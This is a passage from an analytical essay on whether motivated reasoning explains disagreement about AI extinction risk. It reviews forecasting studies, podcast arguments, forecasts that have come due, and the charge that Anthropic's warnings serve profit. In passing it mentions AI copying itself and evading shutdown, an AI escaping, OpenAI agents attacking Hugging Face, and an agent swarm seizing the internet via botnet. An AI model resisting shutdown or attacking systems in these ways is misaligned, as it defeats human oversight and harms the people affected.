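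The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants made forecasts about 33 possible cruxes, but even the best ones explained little. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

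The sceptics expected their estimates to change little partly because those estimates were already low. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising his estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1%. His small expected change is therefore not a sign of stubbornness. The groups also wanted different information, with the concerned group caring most about progress in making AI do what people want, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

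Longer-range expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100. But they disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that the groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group 40%. They were closer partly because this question was broader and also counted a halving of the population or very low average well-being.

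The sceptics don't seem to think AI is harmless. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Still, a wish for reassurance could produce such answers, since a disaster several centuries away threatens nobody alive today. A wish to matter could instead make people expect the decisive moment within their own lifetimes.

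The final explanation was that the two groups held different, more general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents, and also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Someone commenting on the study suggested testing whether that trust was honest by checking if the concerned participants rely on long arguments about most subjects or only about AI. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to; otherwise they may be wrong but are not necessarily biased. Another reader answered that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument, because a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has happened before.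 A fair check would therefore compare how both groups judge other predictions of unprecedented events.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Arguments that people make in public follow a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often last two or three hours. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

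The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker. In 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the conclusions conflicted, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both. The figure for conclusions about AI's effects on jobs was 37%.

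The researchers then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned, the two columns below would match.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
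| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What a word means | 5.5% | 4.0% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed mainly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of people inventing countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. They also disagreed about four other points, such as whether making AI better also makes it safer, but all four depended on how gradual progress will be.

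Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen called the arguments for extinction untestable and contradictory, while Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might escape. This resembles the 2023 groups' disagreement about theoretical arguments. But across all AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

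These percentages are approximate. The two models that worked separately found the same conflict in about 74% of cases and traced it to exactly the same claims in 60%. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the interviews depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, so the models probably summarised individual speakers better than they located the exact point of conflict.

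Koçak and colleagues also warn that the reasons people express may not be the private reasons that led to their opinions. An executive could give a coherent argument about gradual progress but believe it mainly because he owns shares. Speakers from industry reached pessimistic conclusions less often than academics, as critics who say industry pay biases people would predict, but a selection effect could produce the same difference.

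The types of disagreement don't settle the question of motive either. People who honestly start from different assumptions should disagree most about forecasts and causes, because nobody can look up the answers. For the same reason, wishful thinking can also influence those judgments most.

### How often guests explain their opponents

The study's appendix gives a rough measure of how common psychologizing is in long interviews. It sorts 216 arguments about existential risk by the causal story behind them. Six speakers making pessimistic arguments blame complacency or denial, including researchers' reluctance to face unsettling risks. Two of the optimistic arguments are that fiction has taught people to fear robots. Another is that prominent men talk of extinction because they feel that cleverer machines threaten their status, and another is that such talk is like a new religion.

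Together these account for ten arguments, about 5% of the total, and the two sides used them at similar rates (5% of pessimistic arguments and 4% of optimistic ones). A strict count would be lower, because complacency need not involve a motive, someone who learned a fear from films did not necessarily want to believe it, and the comparison with religion is mainly a complaint about missing evidence.

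The speakers may have made more such remarks than the appendix records, because the models summarised each interview and then kept only the reasons for a conclusion about AI, which would have removed passing insults. Guests with two hours to explain themselves may also rely less on insults than people writing short posts. But the low count suggests that influential people on both sides can argue about AI risk at length without discussing why their opponents believe what they do.

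### What would separate motive from honest disagreement

Eight weeks of argument should change little if people are protecting a belief that suits them, but also if they are like Anna and Ben. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found it puzzling that people who were methodically following the evidence would fail to converge. They found it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. As support, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

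That pattern has an innocent explanation too. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. People also look for confirmation of beliefs they would gladly give up, so doing this does not show that they want the belief to be true.

Scholars also commonly keep their views after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The small shift in the AI groups' views is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual was wrong with them.

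Readers of the institute's summary argued about which group had more reason to be biased. One, a superforecaster from the earlier tournament, said that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. A participant in the 2023 study objected that the organisers had chosen these sceptics for their scepticism, so their failure to be persuaded was less informative than it would have been from randomly chosen forecasters. One of the sceptics agreed in part, but thought it still meant something that many hours of debate had not raised their estimates by even a few points. He is right that this is some evidence against the arguments they heard, though it doesn't show what motivated the people who made them.

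People can also keep a belief because nobody has offered them the right evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with an AI that answered each person's particular reasons substantially and durably weakened their conspiracy beliefs. Many psychologists had assumed that conspiracy theorists ignore evidence because they want to believe. In the 2023 study, the evidence that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other, so a participant could argue well for weeks without addressing an opponent's main doubt.

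A better test would compare how far people change their estimates with how far they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to about 3.4% if a certain event happened by 2030 and lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't. Suppose sceptics like him lower their estimates as promised after good news but don't raise them after bad news. Their priors can't explain the difference, because they chose the size of both changes, but a wish for reassurance would explain it well. Pessimists would fail the same test if they raised their estimates after bad news but ignored good news. If both groups changed their estimates by about as much as they had said they would, that would favour honest disagreement. If neither changed much in either direction, pride or habit would be a better explanation than a wish for one outcome.

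Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers by 2030, so researchers could ask the original participants for new estimates. But as Rosenberg and colleagues mention, participants may picture different events when they answer the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless fault that technically counts. If the harmless fault happens, the worried person could reasonably change her mind less than she said she would. Participants should therefore describe in advance what kind of event they have in mind.

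Twenty-two people are also too few to detect a modest bias. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies of political ideology, with 6,181 participants in all, that measured how well people's changes of belief followed the evidence. The differences between political groups were very small. A similar study of AI risk would need many optimists and pessimists who had seen the same results.

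Even people who respond perfectly to new evidence may have started from a prior partly shaped by wishful thinking. To check this, a researcher could look at what they assumed about other technologies before they had thought much about AI. A forecaster who had always expected new inventions to change the world slowly did not adopt that assumption to feel safe from AI.

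## What forecasts that have come due show about bias

Suppose two groups of homeowners predict how long their building work will take. One group is living in a hotel and longs to move back in, and the other is happy to wait. Both groups guess six weeks, but the hotel group's work takes ten. The hotel group's low guess doesn't look like wishful thinking, because the group that was happy to wait guessed the same.

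If wishful thinking biases forecasts, the errors should favor the outcome the forecaster wants, and they should be larger among people who want it more. An accuser needs to show both, because an error that people make regardless of what they want probably has another cause. The errors should also come from separate questions. If an unbiased forecaster makes ten independent mistakes, the chance that nine or more of the guesses are too low is only about 1%. But if all ten answers depended on the price of timber, one unexpected price change could explain every mistake.

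Most AI forecasts that have come due are about what AI can do and when. Different wishes would push these forecasts in different directions.

| Wish | Expected error |
|---|---|
| To live long enough for AI to cure one's illness | Expects progress too soon |
| To sell AI products or attract investors | Expects progress too soon |
| To win attention or donations by warning | Expects progress too soon |
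| To put off a catastrophe that one dreads | Expects progress too late |
| To keep human abilities special | Expects progress too late |

Pessimists could have the third wish or the fourth. Few of them want powerful AI to come soon, since they fear it will kill them. An accuser therefore has to say which wish he means before looking at the forecasts, or any error will seem to confirm his charge.

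### Human-level AI within a lifetime

According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed it in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers and compared the predicted dates with the year each predictor would turn 70. According to Kelly, the years matched for all of them, but nobody kept the data.

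Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Their database held 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die, so they measured the gap between that year and the predicted arrival of AI. If the law were true, most gaps would be close to zero. Only 12 (22%) were within five years either way. If the gaps had been spread evenly over 60 years, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window.

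AI Impacts later ran another check on an edited version of the data, correlating people's ages with how long they predicted AI would take. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old might predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in ten, so the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017, practically zero. The law may still hold for predictions about copying minds into computers, which would save people from death much more directly than human-level AI would.

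Armstrong and Sotala also examined the suspicion that experts always put AI 15 to 25 years away, near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. They found weak evidence for this, as 34% of the expert predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead. Non-experts gave very similar dates, which suggested that expertise added nothing.

That comparison was mistaken. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, and a few people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, which doesn't affect the test of lifespans. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

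| Predictor | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build AGI have the most to gain from the belief that it is near, so a critic of their motives would expect these figures. But people who think AGI is a century away seldom devote their careers to it, and this selection effect would produce the same pattern. Armstrong also warned that the data were very sparse.

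### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a better test because 38 of its 172 questions had come due by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

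| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about AI in the long run. If their worry had led them to exaggerate what AI would soon be able to do, we would expect them to have overestimated progress.

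The superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger from AI and made the larger error about its progress. Their climate forecasts suggest that they assumed technology in general changes slowly, which is a simpler explanation than the wish for reassurance an accuser might allege. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which put them closer to the truth about AI and further from it about climate technology.

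The AI results are also weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they appear, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Because they aren't, the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

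Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did much better than members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended current trends. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Forecasts in an earlier experiment erred in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Wishful thinking could make people repeat an error like this, but so could a forecasting method that works well for elections and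 wars and badly for AI.

### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

If pessimists exaggerate because they want to be proved right, a group of mostly pessimists should overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes such a group. Three-quarters of the 421 forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half of them expected such AI by 2030.

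| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
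| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated only two of these measures. One was public concern, which campaigners would presumably like to see rise, so wishful thinking may explain the error. But people who think about AI all day may also overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. Forecasters with short timelines were about as accurate as those with longer ones, so there is no sign in these results that short timelines came with worse judgement.

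### Taylor's charge about funding

In 2019, Jessica Taylor blamed short timelines on the pursuit of funding. The organisation she criticised expected human-level AI within about twenty years, so its forecast isn't due until about 2039. That forecast was earlier than the field's at the time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

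AI progress has mostly been faster than even fairly bold forecasts. If money had inflated the short timelines, progress should have been slower than those timelines implied. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 thought AI would not solve a major open mathematical problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

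Taylor had relied on Gary Marcus for most of the technical case, and his later record doesn't help her. Marcus called Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw that progress.

The best evidence for Taylor's charge comes from the forecasts of people who run AI companies. Todd found that they were almost the only group to expect too much too soon. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. They also have the strongest commercial reason to promise rapid progress, so their errors are in the direction the directional test predicts. Those errors were small, though, and their forecasts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters' were. Todd took part in the debate he is grading, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but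 he rates several of his own forecasts as much too slow.

Taylor could still be right about the pressure for money, since an organisation could have shortened its timeline to please donors and been right by luck. But she made the charge to explain an exaggeration, and so far most of the errors have been in the other direction. She had also said that she wasn't certain human-level AI would take longer than twenty years.

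### Pinker's forecasts of limited progress

Alexander (2026) says in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's forecasts were also too low. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027" and is one of Pinker's main opponents, so he had reason to choose Pinker's worst predictions. The predictions he cites go back to 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2.

In 2022 the two men took part in a debate about errors that Marcus had found in GPT-2 and GPT-3. For example, the models could not count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander argued that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

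Pinker's three errors, though suspiciously all in the same direction, follow from one theory. He thinks that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply be increased, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Someone who held this theory without any wish about AI would have made the same forecasts. Pinker did have a reason to want slow progress, because he had dismissed fears of an AI takeover in a 2018 book. But many superforecasters and AI researchers also underestimated progress, and most of them had written no such book.

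A change of standards would be better evidence of bias. If Pinker had treated GPT-3's failures as important evidence about AI's limits, but treated later models' success on the same problems as irrelevant, his theory would not explain why he treated them differently.

### How "AI 2027" is tracking

Pinker in turn makes fun of the date in "AI 2027", which was about six weeks away when he wrote. In the scenario, AI takes over programmers' work and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. As Pinker acknowledges, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

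*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, something the scenario expected after twelve months would take about eighteen. The best model scored 74.5% on the software-repair test by mid-2025, for example, when the scenario had predicted 85%. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

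By these figures, the scenario's predictions were somewhat early overall, as critics who think pessimists exaggerate for attention would expect. Its authors are grading their own work, but a separate count, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, is broadly consistent with theirs. Of 53 predictions, it lists 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track and four as behind, with the rest still unclear or impossible to test.

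The authors' more recent errors were in the opposite direction. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. People who exaggerate the pace of AI to get attention would not usually underestimate it like this.

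Other critics suspect that pessimists push their deadlines back as the dates get near. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. His median was about 2028 when "AI 2027" appeared, and by late 2025 he had pushed it back to around 2029 or 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. If that date passes without such AI and he simply chooses a later one, Valentine's suspicion will look much more plausible.

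### From speed to danger

Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill people. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the others. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the next few years than about how dangerous it would be.

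Some optimists have to reconsider, because their low estimates of the risk depended on slow progress. Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely this century because human-level AI was a hundred years away can no longer rely on that reason. Kapoor and Narayanan have much less to reconsider, since their view already allows for rapid progress.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and most of those about AI again concern its abilities and economic effects. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, it will support the experts' view of timelines but won't show whether anyone can control AGI.

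A few of the forecasts that Epoch AI examined were more directly about danger. The mostly worried group predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Together these imply that one or two of the three ratings would rise, and all three did. The pessimists did not exaggerate on this small test, but a higher rating means that a model could help someone cause harm, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will cause extinction.

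## A worked case: do AI companies warn of extinction for profit?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. About six weeks later his company published its plan to sell shares to the public, and critics on the left and the right suspected that the warnings were good for business. All seven checks can be applied to their accusation, because Amodei's recorded statements about the danger go back to 2013 and Anthropic has now had to describe it to investors.

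### Stating the three versions

Some critics say that AI companies' warnings of extinction advertise their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing useful work for a business. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

Others say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI does now, such as copying writers' work. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, says that Amodei's remedies are weak and that nothing substantive suggests Anthropic is reining in its development. On his view the warnings hide continued development rather than present harms, so an accuser has to specify what the warnings are supposed to hide.

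According to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the most popular version of the accusation is that companies want rules only a few big firms can satisfy. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. David Sacks made this charge in October 2025, when he responded to Jack Clark's essay about AI coming to life by accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). But he was then discussing claims that Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property, so he could be right about Anthropic's motive there and still be wrong about its warnings of extinction.

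The charge also comes from people who want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Advertising | Distraction | Shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gains | Customers and investors who take danger as a sign of power | Less attention to present harms | Rules that cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic |
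| What the charge predicts | The company stresses extinction most when it is selling something | Warnings get louder when present harms are in the news, and leave them out | The company's proposals spare its own business |
| What would count against it | The company plays the danger down to buyers | Warnings that also cover present harms | Proposals that would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone |

Each version can be a charge that Anthropic's leaders are lying because they don't believe the warnings, or a milder charge that they believe the warnings but choose what to say, and when, with profit in mind.

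The accusers have interests as well, so if a financial stake were enough to discredit Amodei, it would also discredit Sacks. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that concern about AI safety is a "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated. He adds that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too.

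### Evidence that the belief came first

Alexander argues that all three versions are clearly false. His best evidence is a 62-page debate about strategy from October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others worried about AI. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He feared that companies in an arms race would neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate.

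Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* also quotes Amodei as telling 80,000 Hours that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Émile Torres, who wrote the article, uses such quotations to ask why people who fear AI have done so much to build it. One answer Torres gives is the familiar argument that somebody will build it anyway, which people wouldn't need as a justification if they thought the danger was imaginary.

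The early dates are weaker evidence for other company leaders, whose statements can't show that the belief came before the business. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and he co-founded OpenAI the same year.

The departures Alexander cites are good evidence that the people who left meant what they said, but not that their bosses did. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI, though in the end he kept them. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%.

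Finally, Alexander points out that researchers with no company to promote are worried too. He cites the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also cites the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although he mentions that Hinton had to leave Google to speak out. His comparison with LeCun is more telling, because LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If warnings were good for business, LeCun would have a reason to issue them too.

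### Evidence that the belief is useful

Karpf (2026), who makes the best case against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts most of this. He thinks that Amodei believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

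In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets out three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. The first is the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. Karpf objects that evaluators who sit at Anthropic's desks and earn much less than its staff will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

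Amodei also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing every company tends to keep the leader in front, and Karpf describes Anthropic as the company now winning the race. Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, made little sense at the time. He says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. That is plausible, but the change in his position also suits a company that has since taken the lead.

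A reputation for safety can help the company more directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so such a reputation is worth a lot of money. This doesn't show that fear of extinction attracts recruits, since people may like a careful employer without wanting its product to be frightening.

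The warnings also grew stronger as the share sale approached. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described serious risks but urged readers to avoid "doomerism". On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft share-sale documents to the American securities regulator. Amodei made his call to slow down in September, and the company filed publicly on 26 October.

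However, the timing also fits other explanations. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been improving much faster since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's later estimate of progress at Anthropic supports the first reason. Coxon had also resigned days before the September essay, so Amodei may have been responding to bad publicity.

### Would the proposed rules shut out rivals?

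Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit Sacks's charge well. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies not working at the frontier, whereas someone plotting to crush start-ups would want rules that burden them. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's largest rivals, responded favourably to his September essay. Their agreement doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because large companies might still gain together at the expense of newcomers who want to reach the frontier.

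In November Amodei went further and proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that such self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. A binding limit would therefore hurt Anthropic's business, but it would hurt its rivals too. Nobody has shown who would lose more, and the charge depends on that.

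Sacks proposed a simpler test in September, when he told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If Anthropic had slowed down alone, the expense would have made that strong evidence of sincerity. Its failure to do so is weaker evidence of insincerity, because someone who believes that rivals would carry on regardless has a good reason to want a rule that binds everybody. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

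### What Anthropic told investors

If warning of extinction is good advertising, Anthropic should have emphasized the risk when it was selling shares, and at first sight it did. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warns in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

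But most of those pages are about other things, such as cyberattacks, regulation and enormous commitments to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down considerably to sound like a normal company. This counts against the advertising version, because the company said less about extinction to investors than its head had said in public. The founders did tell investors in their letter that Anthropic was founded largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, but that advertises the company's carefulness, which is easier to sell than the risk of extinction.

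The filing is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies must disclose serious risks, and they are more likely to get into legal trouble for omitting one than for including one that never happens. Because Anthropic's own staff kept talking about extinction, a lawyer would probably have advised mentioning it even if the founders thought it absurd.

The same filing weakens the claim that companies warn of extinction to distract from present harms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also discusses phishing, malware and the concentration of wealth and power. Anthropic had to disclose risks to its business, but Amodei had no such duty when he listed cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control in his September essay. Neither document shows whether the warnings led newspapers to print less about present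 harms. A researcher could test this by counting articles on extinction and on present harms before and after each warning.

Nolan also describes Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. This suggests that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles before sales, though this case was not about extinction.

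### Base rates, selection, disagreement and forecasts

The survey of researchers is most useful as a base rate. If half the people in a field hold a belief without being paid to hold it, finding the same belief among the field's executives would not be surprising. Fundraising also has a base rate. If Anthropic spent half its time raising money or preparing to, half its warnings would coincide with fundraising even if nobody planned it.

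A selection effect explains why Anthropic in particular warns so much. According to Alexander, Amodei led a group at OpenAI that cared about safety and usually lost to a group focused on business. People from the losing side then founded Anthropic, so it would probably have been full of worried people even if worrying were bad for sales.

Part of the quarrel about remedies is ordinary disagreement. Amodei, Karpf and Sacks could agree on the size of the danger and still disagree about whether companies, government agencies or the courts should deal with it. Someone who thinks a safety practice is right will usually adopt it and then recommend it to others, so it is not very suspicious that Anthropic wants rules resembling its own practices.

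No forecast can settle the matter yet. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he was exaggerating to sell something, AI should fall well short of this. But he said only that he worried a swarm "could" do this, so people may argue about the result.

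### The arithmetic for lying and for using a sincere belief

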